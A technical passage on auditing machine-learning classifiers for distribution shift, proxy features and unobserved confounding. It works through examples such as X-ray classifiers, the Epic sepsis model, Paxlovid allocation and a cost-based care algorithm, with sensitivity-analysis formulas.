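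The token-only classifier from the earlier X-ray example illustrates the terms, with X as the token alone. In training, each hospital supplies half the films, and the classifier misclassifies 10 percent of each hospital's films. Suppose the first hospital later supplies 80 percent of the films and starts to X-ray many healthy outpatients, which raises the error rate on its films to 40 percent. The overall error rate then rises from 10 to 34 percent.

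In the shared distribution, 68 percent of films come from the first hospital. The first term is zero because the training error was the same for both tokens. The second is 0.68 × 30, or about 20.5 points. The third is 3.5 points because the first hospital's share rises from 68 to 80 percent and its films are now harder to classify.

Importance weights on the inputs would predict no increase in error here, since both tokens had the same error in training, so reweighting could not have predicted even the 3.5 points that DISDE attributes to the inputs. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, since the terms use different versions of P(Y|X). An auditor who wants to know whether reweighting explains a drop should also compute the reweighted accuracy and compare it with the real accuracy, if there is enough overlap.

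Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. The table gives each term in percentage points of lost accuracy.

| Training data and deployment data | First term | Second term (conditional shift) | Third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
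| Only people aged 25 or under to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |

The model trained in West Virginia was 70 percent accurate there and 61 percent accurate in Maryland. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. The second term accounts for about three-quarters of the drop, with a standard error of roughly one point. Making the West Virginia sample resemble Maryland's in the recorded features would not have fixed that part of the drop. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent.

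Reweighting did raise the accuracy of the model trained mostly on young people, from 69 to 80 percent on the general population. The third term was the largest, but the training data still included some older people, whom reweighting could count more heavily. The model trained only on young people had no older people in its training data, so the researchers had to add some, which raised its accuracy from 66 to 73 percent.

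A large second term therefore means that weights on X can't explain most of the drop, but it doesn't show that the model relied on a proxy. The West Virginia model failed because it lacked a useful feature, and a classifier that relied on a hospital token whose meaning had changed could produce the same pattern. A swap test could distinguish the two cases.

The result also depends on which features the auditor uses. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use in satellite images, one trained in the ordinary way on images from before 2013 and the other trained with a method called DANN. DANN also uses unlabelled images from deployment, and trains the network so that its internal features don't reveal whether an image came from the training set or from deployment. The researchers used these internal features in place of X.

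The ordinary network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on images from 2016 onwards, almost none of it in the second term, which measures conditional shift. The DANN network lost 7.0 points, 5.3 of them in that term. DANN had made the features look alike in the two periods, but the relation between features and labels differed from one period to the other. The same change in the images can thus appear as a covariate shift in one network's features and as a conditional shift in another's.

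DISDE requires labelled cases from deployment. It also works only for measures that average over individual cases, such as accuracy, so it can't be used with F1, worst-group accuracy, or AUC, which compares pairs of cases.

### Subgroups and inputs without a match

Liu and colleagues look for the inputs where P(Y|X) differs most between two places, because an overall drop in performance can hide a severe failure in a small group. They fit one model to each place, with both samples weighted towards the shared distribution, then fit a small decision tree to predict where the two models disagree most. Between California and Puerto Rico, predictions of income differed most for college graduates in business and education jobs. An auditor could start by collecting labels for people in that group.

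*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a more formal approach called SHIFT. It first tests whether a covariate or conditional shift has caused an unacceptably large loss of performance in any subgroup. If so, it tests whether a change in a smaller set of variables can explain the loss. In an X-ray audit, the first test might find a large loss on films from one ward, and the second might trace it to a change in the relation between the scanner and pneumonia. Singh and colleagues report that in real data SHIFT found interpretable subgroups and suggested corrections that reduced the performance loss in those subgroups.

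Other methods test for a shift without measuring its effect on a model. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides separate tests for changes in X, Y, X|Y and Y|X, with statistics that let users compare the sizes of the changes. An auditor can use such a test to detect a change in P(Y|X), but in a large dataset even a change too small to affect accuracy can be statistically significant.

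Conditional shift is hard to estimate with any method for inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions, such as films with a new hospital's token, because there is no old P(Y|X) to compare with. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the usual measure, an average difference between the old and new P(Y|X), can then take arbitrary values. DISDE avoids this by measuring conditional shift only on shared inputs. Its second term therefore excludes the films with the new token, which contribute to the third term.

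Chen and Xia propose a definition of conditional shift that covers all inputs. They pair training inputs with nearby deployment inputs using optimal transport, which matches the two input distributions at the lowest total distance. Conditional shift is then the average difference between the label distributions of the paired inputs. For a yes-or-no label, the difference within a pair is the gap between the two probabilities of a yes.

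This measure always has a definite value, but it can be positive even when the relation between inputs and labels is the same everywhere. Suppose the risk of a disease is 10 percent at age 50 and 20 percent at age 60 in every hospital. If all the training patients are 50 and all the deployment patients are 60, the method pairs them and gives a conditional shift of 0.10. The result also depends on how the auditor measures distance between inputs, which is hard to choose for X-rays. The measure is useful for bounding a model's error, as Chen and Xia do, but a positive value doesn't prove that the meaning of any feature has changed.

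### Fairness at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether removing demographic shortcuts still helps when a classifier moves to a new hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, with one network for each combination of four labels, four attributes (age, race, sex, and race and sex together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They then tested the networks on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

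The main measure was a fairness gap, the difference between two patient groups in how often a network misses illness. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups was as large as 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of label and attribute that Yang and colleagues highlight.

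On new films from Boston, the rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Two methods for removing shortcuts, GroupDRO and DANN, closed this gap with little change in AUC. GroupDRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, while DANN was used here to hide the patient's demographic group instead of the source of the image. In the networks that label films as showing no disease, however, smaller fairness gaps went with larger differences in calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates.

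The improvement did not reliably carry over to other sites. For each of the 16 combinations of label and attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between a network's fairness gap in Boston and its gap on the outside data. The correlation ranged from 0.98, for effusion and age, to −0.50, for collapsed lungs and race and sex together. It was negative for five combinations and positive but below 0.5 for three more. Fairness in Boston was therefore a weak or misleading guide to fairness elsewhere for half of the combinations, while AUC carried over much better.

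One network was trained on CheXpert films to recognise X-rays without disease, and on CheXpert it missed illness equally often in women and men. On the Boston films, its rate of missed illness rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that testing on CheXpert alone could not have revealed. The cause could be a proxy whose association with illness had changed, or sick women's films may have been harder to read in Boston.

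Removing demographic information still helped on average. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network using only data from the original site, across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. Networks chosen for encoding the attribute least had smaller gaps at the outside sites than networks chosen for their small gap at the original site. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gap. A developer who can't test at the new hospital therefore has some reason to prefer a network that encodes demographics weakly.

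The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the evidence for this preference. A rank test on 42 combinations can't give such a small value, so the calculation probably treated 1,000 bootstrap resamples as separate observations. CheXpert was the only outside dataset that recorded race, so the findings about race come from a single new site.

### A sepsis score and the doctors' own orders

A proxy can also make an evaluation within a single hospital misleading. The Epic sepsis model is a widely used logistic regression that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It updates each patient's score every 20 minutes from the hospital's electronic records. It is meant to warn staff before sepsis develops, when early treatment can save lives.

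Doctors who suspect sepsis often act before the patient meets its formal definition. They measure blood lactate, order blood cultures, or start antibiotics and fluids, and each order enters the patient's record. Because these orders accompany sepsis, a model that relies on them can score well in a test while flagging only patients whose doctors already suspect it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined this with records from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 stays (4.9 percent). The researchers took the highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier. The last two columns use the hospital's alert threshold of 6 on a scale from 0 to 100.

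| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, sepsis is about as common among flagged stays as among all stays. An alert at that stage therefore gave doctors almost no information about who would develop sepsis.

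The middle row may not be a fair test of early warning, even though it excludes everything after the onset of sepsis, because one of the relevant orders came before the formal onset in 84.8 percent of sepsis cases. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a similar gap in a survey of 153 clinicians, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time given by a definition that developers often use as a training label.

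The model's AUC was 0.53 using only scores from before any blood culture order, and 0.61 using only scores from before any fluid order. Doctors often order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so the lower AUC is consistent with the model depending partly on their suspicion. Kamran and colleagues also suspect that the model's use of antibiotics as an input contributes to the problem.

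An earlier cut-off also gives a model less information of every kind. The median number of laboratory and medication orders was 22 at the first relevant order, compared with 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first relevant order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

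The comparison model lost 0.09 without using any orders, so earlier and scarcer data may explain more than half of the Epic model's loss of 0.15. The remaining 0.06 is the better estimate of what the orders contributed, but it is uncertain because nursing scores may also reflect staff concern and the two models differ in other ways. The AUC below 0.5 may partly result from using the highest score in each period, since patients without sepsis may have had more time to reach a high score.

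Anyone with access to the model could easily test its reliance directly by entering the same patient record with and without an antibiotic order and comparing the scores. Kamran and colleagues had only the model's scores, so they couldn't establish how much of its performance came from the orders. Their study does show that the model gave no useful early warning at this hospital.

An Epic spokesperson responded in the Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that organisations using the model in other workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients. The model could benefit patients even if it adds little before doctors act, for example if an alert speeds up care that has already begun. However, Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics.

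The orders could cause this problem without any change in P(Y|X). They may be equally informative about sepsis throughout a stay, but when a warning would help most, nobody has placed an order yet. The evaluation therefore has to use only the information available at that time.

### Keeping the proxy and adjusting the model

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, argue that a proxy can provide useful information about how common a disease is in a patient's group. If the developer can find out how its association with the disease has changed, the model can keep using the proxy with corrected probabilities instead of dropping it.

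Let A be the proxy, as before. The correction multiplies the model's probability for each combination of proxy and label by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one:

Q(a,y|x) ∝ P(a,y|x) × Q(a,y) / P(a,y).

Rescaling the results to add up to 1 and then summing over the values of a gives the probability of the disease. Like forecasts from the group weights, the correction assumes that Q(X|A,Y) = P(X|A,Y), so only the sizes of the groups may change.

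Suppose the appearance of the lungs on a film is twice as likely if the patient has pneumonia as if the patient does not. In training, the odds of pneumonia at the first hospital were 9 to 1, so the odds for this film are 18 to 1, a probability of 95 percent. If the hospital's odds later fall to 1 to 4, the correct odds for the film are 2 to 4, or 33 percent. A classifier that ignores the token and assumes an overall rate of 50 percent would give 67 percent. That is closer than the 95 percent from a classifier that still uses the training odds, but still too high for this hospital.

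An algorithm can estimate the new group frequencies from unlabelled films. It starts with the training frequencies and uses them to estimate the probability that each new film belongs to each group. It averages these probabilities to get new frequencies, then repeats both steps until the frequencies stabilise. This requires a record of the proxy for at least some of the training cases, well-calibrated probabilities, and training cases from every group that occurs in deployment.

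Sun and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert chest X-rays while varying the association between the patient's sex and effusion. The ordinary classifier's AUC fell steadily as the association moved away from its training value, while classifiers trained to ignore sex had a roughly constant AUC. The adjusted classifier did better than the classifiers that ignored sex, especially when the association was strong in either direction, because sex was then most informative about effusion.

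The method can make predictions much worse for a small group. The next table compares the worst-group accuracy of an ordinarily trained model and the adjusted model on four standard datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 93.7% |
| CivilComments | 68.3% | 74.9% |
| MNLI | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 80.8% | 51.3% |

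The adjustment is designed to give the best predictions across the whole deployment population, so it makes the model less likely to predict combinations that are rare there. This probably explains the large fall on CelebA. Sun and colleagues also note that there may be good reasons not to use an attribute such as race or sex at all, even when it improves accuracy.

If the films within a group change, the algorithm will still produce frequencies, and without labelled cases from the new hospital the developer may not notice that they are wrong. Adjustment also can't fix a sepsis model that depends on doctors' orders. Before the first order, every patient has the same value for that proxy, so new frequencies can't help the model distinguish between patients.

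## Unobserved confounders and sensitivity analysis

Reweighting can balance only recorded variables. If an unrecorded variable influences both a feature and the label, an auditor can approve a feature that will fail in deployment. If it influences both the model's errors and the groups being compared, the auditor can wrongly conclude that the model relies on a feature. Collecting more data on the same variables does not prevent either error.

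### A false clearance

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will stay, Y, and its table includes the number of each patient's ward, V. Staff send sicker patients to higher-numbered wards, but nobody records how sick a patient was on arrival, U. In suitable units,

Y = U + noise

V = U + noise.

U and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The covariance of Y and V is then 1 and the variance of V is 2, so a regression of Y on V has a slope of 0.5.

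The ward number V has no effect on the length of stay Y. If the table contained U, the best prediction of Y would be U, and V would add nothing. Without U, the best prediction is 0.5V, so V belongs to the minimal stable variable set, the smallest set of columns that predicts the average outcome as well as all the columns together. Weights that depend only on recorded columns do not change the average stay on each ward, so the slope on V stays at 0.5.

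Suppose another hospital numbers its wards in the opposite direction, so that V = −U + noise and the correct slope is −0.5. The old model's mean squared error rises from 1.5 to 3.5. A model that ignored V and always predicted the average would have an error of 2 at both hospitals.

The auditor could not have detected this problem from the first hospital's table, because the same data would arise if the ward itself affected the length of stay, with Y = 0.5V + noise and a noise variance of 1.5. In that case, a slope of 0.5 could be right for the second hospital too. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, point out that in general many causal models can produce the same data set, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge.

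An audit of the model's output would show that it relies on V, but the audit of Y wrongly suggests that this reliance is safe.

### A false alarm

The opposite error can occur in the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays, where token and disease agree on 900 films and conflict on 100. Suppose the classifier does not use the token. It is right on 97 percent of films from fixed scanners and 50 percent of films from portable ones, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move. Portable films make up 5 percent of the agreeing films and 80 percent of the conflicting ones.

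| | Fixed scanner | Portable scanner | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing films | 855 | 45 | 94.7% |
| Conflicting films | 20 | 80 | 59.4% |

The accuracies are averages over the two scanner types. For the conflicting films, the average is 0.20 × 97 + 0.80 × 50 = 59.4 percent. Weighting the films so that the token no longer predicts the disease lowers overall accuracy from 91.1 to 77.0 percent. An auditor who didn't know about the scanners would probably blame the token for the drop.

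The gap disappears within each scanner type. The classifier is right on 97 percent of fixed-scanner films and 50 percent of portable films, whether or not the token agrees with the disease. The auditor could have made this comparison if the hospital had recorded the scanner type, but the result would have been imprecise because only 20 conflicting films come from fixed scanners.

### How strong would the hidden variable have to be?

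An auditor who can't observe a confounder can still calculate how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of sensitivity analysis to a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer by Cornfield and colleagues. Some critics of the link had suggested that a hidden trait caused people both to smoke and to get cancer. Cornfield and colleagues replied that if smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the difference.

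The same argument applies to the X-rays. The classifier is wrong on 40.6 percent of the conflicting films and 5.35 percent of the agreeing ones, a ratio of 7.6. If a hidden type of difficult film explains the whole difference, that type must be at least 7.6 times as common among the conflicting films. Portable films are 16 times as common there, so they could explain it.

A fuller analysis has three steps:

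1. Choose a limit, Λ. Once the hidden variable is known, the odds that a film is a conflicting one may be at most Λ times higher or lower than the overall odds.
2. Calculate the range of accuracies that the classifier could have on conflicting films if they had the same mix of the hidden variable as the agreeing films.
3. Find the smallest Λ for which this range includes the accuracy on agreeing films, and compare that Λ with the strength of recorded variables.

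If the classifier is wrong on a share e of the conflicting films, its adjusted error rate can be no lower than the larger of e/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − e). It can be no higher than the smaller of Λe and 1 − (1 − e)/Λ. The extremes occur when the hidden variable perfectly separates the films that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. For the example, the ranges are as follows:

| Λ | Possible adjusted accuracy on conflicting films |
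|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden variable) | 59% |
| 2 | 30% to 80% |
| 4 | 15% to 90% |
| 7.6 | 8% to 95% |

The auditor could then report that a hidden variable would need a Λ of at least 7.6 to fully explain the gap. This figure is uncertain because there are only 100 conflicting films. If the classifier's true accuracy on such films were 69 percent, the top of the 95 percent interval, a Λ of 5.8 would be enough.

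Comparing the threshold with recorded variables can mislead, because they show how strong some confounders are but an unrecorded one can be stronger. Suppose that the patient's sex changes the odds by a factor of 1.1, admission through the emergency department changes them by a factor of 3, and scanner type, which nobody recorded, changes them by a factor of 16. A threshold of 7.6 looks safe next to the two recorded factors, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the token.

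Sensitivity analysis is most useful when the auditor has only a log of past predictions and so can't run a swap test.

### Who received Paxlovid

Byun and colleagues used sensitivity analysis to study how American doctors allocated Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. They wanted to know whether patients who would die without the drug were equally likely to get it whatever their race. The quantity of interest in each group is

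P(T=1 | Y(0)=1),

where T=1 means that the patient received the drug and Y(0)=1 means that the patient would die without it. Nobody can observe Y(0) for a treated patient. Doctors may also have judged the danger by signs that are missing from the records, such as how ill a patient looked.

Data from before the drug existed solve part of the problem, because the deaths in that period show the risk without treatment. The study covers 87,584 patients from before the drug was available and 77,412 from afterwards. The recorded characteristics are age, diabetes, obesity, and four diseases of the heart, lungs and blood vessels.

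Using the earlier data requires two assumptions. Among patients of one racial group who would die untreated, the mix of recorded characteristics must be the same in both periods. Patients with the same characteristics must also have the same risk of dying untreated in both periods. The second is the covariate shift assumption again, and it is questionable for COVID-19 because vaccination and new variants changed the risk of death and neither is among the recorded characteristics. The dates of the earlier period are also unclear, since the paper's appendix lists diagnosis on or after the day the drug was approved as a requirement for entering the cohort.

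With these assumptions, we can sometimes bound the treatment rate without any limit on the hidden variable. Byun and colleagues give the example of 100 patients, of whom 90 would die untreated and 50 received treatment. At most 10 of the treated patients would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of the 90 who needed treatment received it, a rate of 44 to 56 percent.

This doesn't work for Paxlovid, because deaths were much rarer than treatment. Between 1 and 2 percent of patients in each group died without the drug, and 8 to 16 percent received it once it was available. The treated patients could include everyone who would have died or none of them, so the bounds run from 0 to 100 percent.

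Byun and colleagues therefore add a limit, γ. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who would survive untreated may be at most γ times more or less likely to get the drug than those who would die. This is a ratio of probabilities, unlike Λ, which limits a ratio of odds. Let π be the share of such patients who got the drug, μ their risk of dying untreated, and t the treatment rate among those who would die. If survivors are treated at r times that rate, then

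π = μt + (1 − μ)rt, so t = π / [μ + r(1 − μ)].

Setting r to γ gives the lowest possible t, and setting it to 1/γ gives the highest. The next table applies the formula to each group's overall rates with γ = 1.11. It is only a rough illustration, since it doesn't account for the patients' characteristics or sampling error.

| Group | Received the drug | Died, before the drug | Range for those who would die |
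|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% to 14.1% |
| Black | 8.1% | 1.7% | 7.3% to 9.0% |
| Asian | 15.7% | 1.0% | 14.1% to 17.4% |

On these rough figures, the ranges for Black and White patients do not overlap until γ reaches about 1.26. The actual analysis accounts for the recorded characteristics and adds 95 percent confidence intervals. In that analysis, Black patients who would die untreated were less likely to get the drug than their White counterparts for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than their Asian counterparts for any γ up to 1.21.

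To judge whether 1.11 is large, Byun and colleagues calculated how much diabetes, a known risk factor for severe COVID-19, changed a patient's estimated chance of treatment. Diabetes changed it by a factor of at most 1.09, so a single hidden variable that affected treatment as much as diabetes did could not remove either gap.

The margin for the Black–White gap is narrow. Two hidden variables of that strength could together reach a factor of 1.09², or 1.19, which exceeds 1.11 but not 1.21. The paper also uses only diabetes as a benchmark, and age might have given a much higher one. One plausible hidden variable is how soon patients sought a test, because Paxlovid treatment has to start within days of the first symptoms.

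However, the bounds allow for an unlikely pattern of confounding. To close the gap, doctors would have to favour the highest-risk patients among Black patients and the lowest-risk among White patients. If the hidden variable had an effect of the same direction and strength in both groups, most of the gap would remain. The finding is therefore probably more robust than it appears from the figure of 1.11, if the assumptions about the earlier period hold.

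### What carries over to a classifier

The Paxlovid study audits doctors' decisions and finds a gap between groups, but it doesn't show which features those decisions depended on. An auditor could apply the same bounds to a classifier by letting T=1 mean that the classifier flagged the patient. If the auditor has all the classifier's inputs, though, it is simpler to run the classifier on records from before anyone used it. Its flags then depend only on recorded inputs, so no hidden variable can have influenced them.

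The bounds are useful when the auditor can't see everything that influenced the decision. The auditor of an X-ray classifier might have the patients' ages and diagnoses but not the films, or nurses might override some alerts for reasons they don't record.

Data from before deployment are valuable in either case, because a classifier in use can change the labels it is evaluated against. If staff treat the patients it flags, some of those patients never develop the illness, and the flags look like false alarms. In the earlier records, no one had acted on a flag. To use those records, the auditor has to assume, as in the Paxlovid study, that the untreated risk for a given set of characteristics has not changed since.

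### Bounds on separate causal paths

A feature such as race can affect a prediction in several ways, and a hidden variable may distort some of them more than others. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) studies predictions of prison sentences and divides the association between race and sentence into a direct effect, an indirect effect through the defendant's criminal history, and a spurious part from shared background factors. It then calculates bounds for each part, given limits on the strength of the hidden confounding.

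Unobserved confounding is easier to handle for a model's predictions than for real criminal sentences, because the auditor can compute the model's prediction for any combination of race, background and criminal history. Only the relation between race and criminal history still needs a bound.

For example, suppose half the defendants belong to one racial group, and 40 percent of that group have a previous conviction. Without hidden confounding, 40 percent of all defendants would have a conviction if everyone lived under that group's circumstances. If a hidden variable can change the odds of belonging to the group by a factor of up to 2, the share could be anywhere from 30 to 55 percent. The estimated effect of race through criminal history becomes correspondingly uncertain.

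Schröder and colleagues also train a neural network to keep the worst case within these bounds below a user-chosen threshold. They compared it with an ordinary network and with one trained for fairness assuming no hidden confounding. The next table shows the average bounds over five runs on artificial data. An effect of zero is ideal.

| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
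| Fair, assuming no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from ordinary fairness training. Allowing for hidden confounding mainly reduced the direct effect, by about 0.05. However, the second network's results had a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, so five runs are weak evidence for the difference. In survey data on American prisoners, the ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case network predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effects in this data, so the result can't confirm that the bounds are right.

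Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, presents an earlier, narrower tool that measures how unfair a supposedly fair model becomes as hidden confounding grows, using either a grid of confounding strengths or an optimisation method. Schröder and colleagues point out that it allows for hidden confounding only between the covariates and makes stronger assumptions about the form of the causal relations.

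### Reporting a sensitivity curve

Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, propose that audits report a curve showing how the main measure varies with the strength of a hidden confounder, instead of a single number. Under their framework, a bank must publish a causal graph before it uses a credit model, and state which paths from gender to the decision are acceptable. The main measure is the share of applicants whose decision would change if their gender changed along the unacceptable paths only. To get the curve, the auditor adds an artificial hidden confounder to the causal model at several strengths, refitting the model and recalculating the share each time.

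The method was tested on 10,000 simulated applicants, with totals matched to Palestinian banking statistics. With direct discrimination against women built into the data, the measure was 0.43. At the greatest confounding strength tested, 1.5, the lower end of its 95 percent interval was still about 0.21, well above the 0.05 threshold for a violation. On a public set of 1,000 German credit records, the measure was 0.20, and the lower end of its interval never fell below 0.17.

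A curve like this shows more than a single estimate, but readers need to know what a strength of 1.5 means. Byun and colleagues used diabetes, a recorded variable, for comparison, but Kareem and Çeliktaş don't make a comparison of this kind. Their curve also depends on the published graph being correct. When they removed the direct path from gender to the decision from the graph, the measure fell from 0.43 to 0.012 and the audit missed the discrimination, so a bank could pass by publishing the wrong graph.

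The simulation that matters most for proxy features also has a problem. It penalises applicants over 55, and age is supposed to stand in for gender. But the published equations generate age independently of gender, so changing an applicant's gender can't affect the decision through age. The reported measure is still 0.39, which suggests that either the equations or the calculation differs from the description.

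### When the label itself is wrong

A hidden variable can also make the recorded label differ from what it is supposed to measure. A well-known case is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that it predicted patients' future health-care costs as a substitute for their need for care. Because of unequal access to care, less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were.

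The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that score, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26 percent more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" estimated the bias's effect on enrolment by simulating the replacement of White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

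The cost label was misleading. In the table of patient characteristics, Black patients had 58 percent more active illnesses on average than White patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. Access to care, the hidden variable, affected the cost label without changing how much care patients needed.

An audit that used cost as the label would have missed this bias. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, the classifiers predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable, well-measured label. Reweighting wouldn't have helped either, because it changes how much each patient counts but not the label.

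Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by comparing the scores with other outcomes, including diagnoses and laboratory results. An auditor can do the same wherever a record contains more than one measure of the intended outcome. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for choosing among such measures, in this case active chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs. It reports that a small sample of 1,024 patients from the health-cost data was enough to identify the least biased one. Such a comparison can't remove the bias if every available measure depends on access to care.

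Sensitivity analysis is then a fallback. Suppose a classifier flags 80 of the 100 patients with a recorded diagnosis in each of two groups, so that its detection rate appears to be the same in both. If 10 more patients in the second group were ill but never diagnosed, the true rate in that group is between 73 and 82 percent, depending on how many of those 10 the classifier flagged. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies this kind of reasoning to fairness measures in general, and credits Fogliato and colleagues with one of the earliest sets of algebraic bounds for mismeasured labels.

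### Recorded stand-ins for the hidden variable

An auditor can sometimes do better than bounds if the data contain another variable that depends on the hidden one. Researchers call such a variable a proxy, but "stand-in" avoids confusion with a proxy feature.

In the ward example, suppose that nurses give each patient a severity score, W = U + noise, with new independent noise of variance 1. Adding W to the regression as an ordinary column only lowers the coefficient on V from 0.5 to 0.33. Even with eight such scores, each with independent noise, the coefficient would still be 0.1.

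A better method uses W to find out how the meaning of V has changed. At the first hospital, the slope of W on V is 0.5, the same as the slope of Y on V. The prediction of Y from V is therefore b times the prediction of W from V, with b = 1. At the second hospital, where the wards run in the opposite direction, the slope of W on V is −0.5. Multiplying by b gives the correct slope of −0.5 for Y without using any of the new patients' lengths of stay.

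This shortcut assumes that the ward has no effect of its own. If it might have an effect c, the first hospital gives only one equation for two unknowns:

0.5 = 0.5b + c.

Both b = 1 with c = 0 and b = 0 with c = 0.5 are solutions, so the auditor still can't tell whether the ward number matters. A third hospital can settle this. Suppose its staff sort patients less strictly, so the slopes of W and Y on V are both 0.25. The second equation is then 0.25 = 0.25b + c, and the only solution to both equations is b = 1 and c = 0.

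*Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) extends this idea to more complicated relations. It replaces the number b with a "bridge function", a function of the stand-ins that has the same average as the label at every value of the hidden variable. The method does not require reconstructing the hidden variable or assuming a form for its distribution. Besides the stand-ins, it requires either data from several source environments or recorded "concepts" that lie between the inputs and the label, such as the findings a radiologist notes before making a diagnosis.

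An earlier method, in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022), needs both concepts and a stand-in for the hidden variable, but only in the training data. The hidden variable must also be categorical, like scanner type, rather than continuous.

These methods depend on some relations staying the same. If the nurses at the second hospital gave every patient half the score, the slope of W on V would be −0.25, and the predicted slope for Y would be half what it should be. The score must also reflect severity rather than the ward. If nurses give higher scores on some wards only because they expect sicker patients there, W no longer isolates U.

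The stand-in must also carry enough information about the hidden variable. When both have a limited number of categories, the usual requirement is that the matrix of probabilities P(W|U) can be inverted. Suppose that the hidden variable is scanner type, and a note saying "ward patient" appears on 90 percent of portable films and 20 percent of fixed-scanner films. If the note appears on 55 percent of films at a new hospital, half of those films are portable:

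(0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.5.

If the two rates were equal, the denominator would be zero and the note would be useless. If they were 52 and 48 percent, the share could be calculated, but an error of one percentage point in the new hospital's rate would change the estimate by 25 points.

*Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) deals with stand-ins that fail this requirement. It groups hidden values that lead to the same distribution of the stand-in and calls each group a latent equivalent class. For example, the note might be equally common on portable films from intensive care and from the emergency department. The data can then show how common portable films are at each hospital, but not what share comes from each department. If a classifier does much worse on films from intensive care, a shift toward those films and away from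 emergency department films could lower its accuracy without changing how often the note appears.
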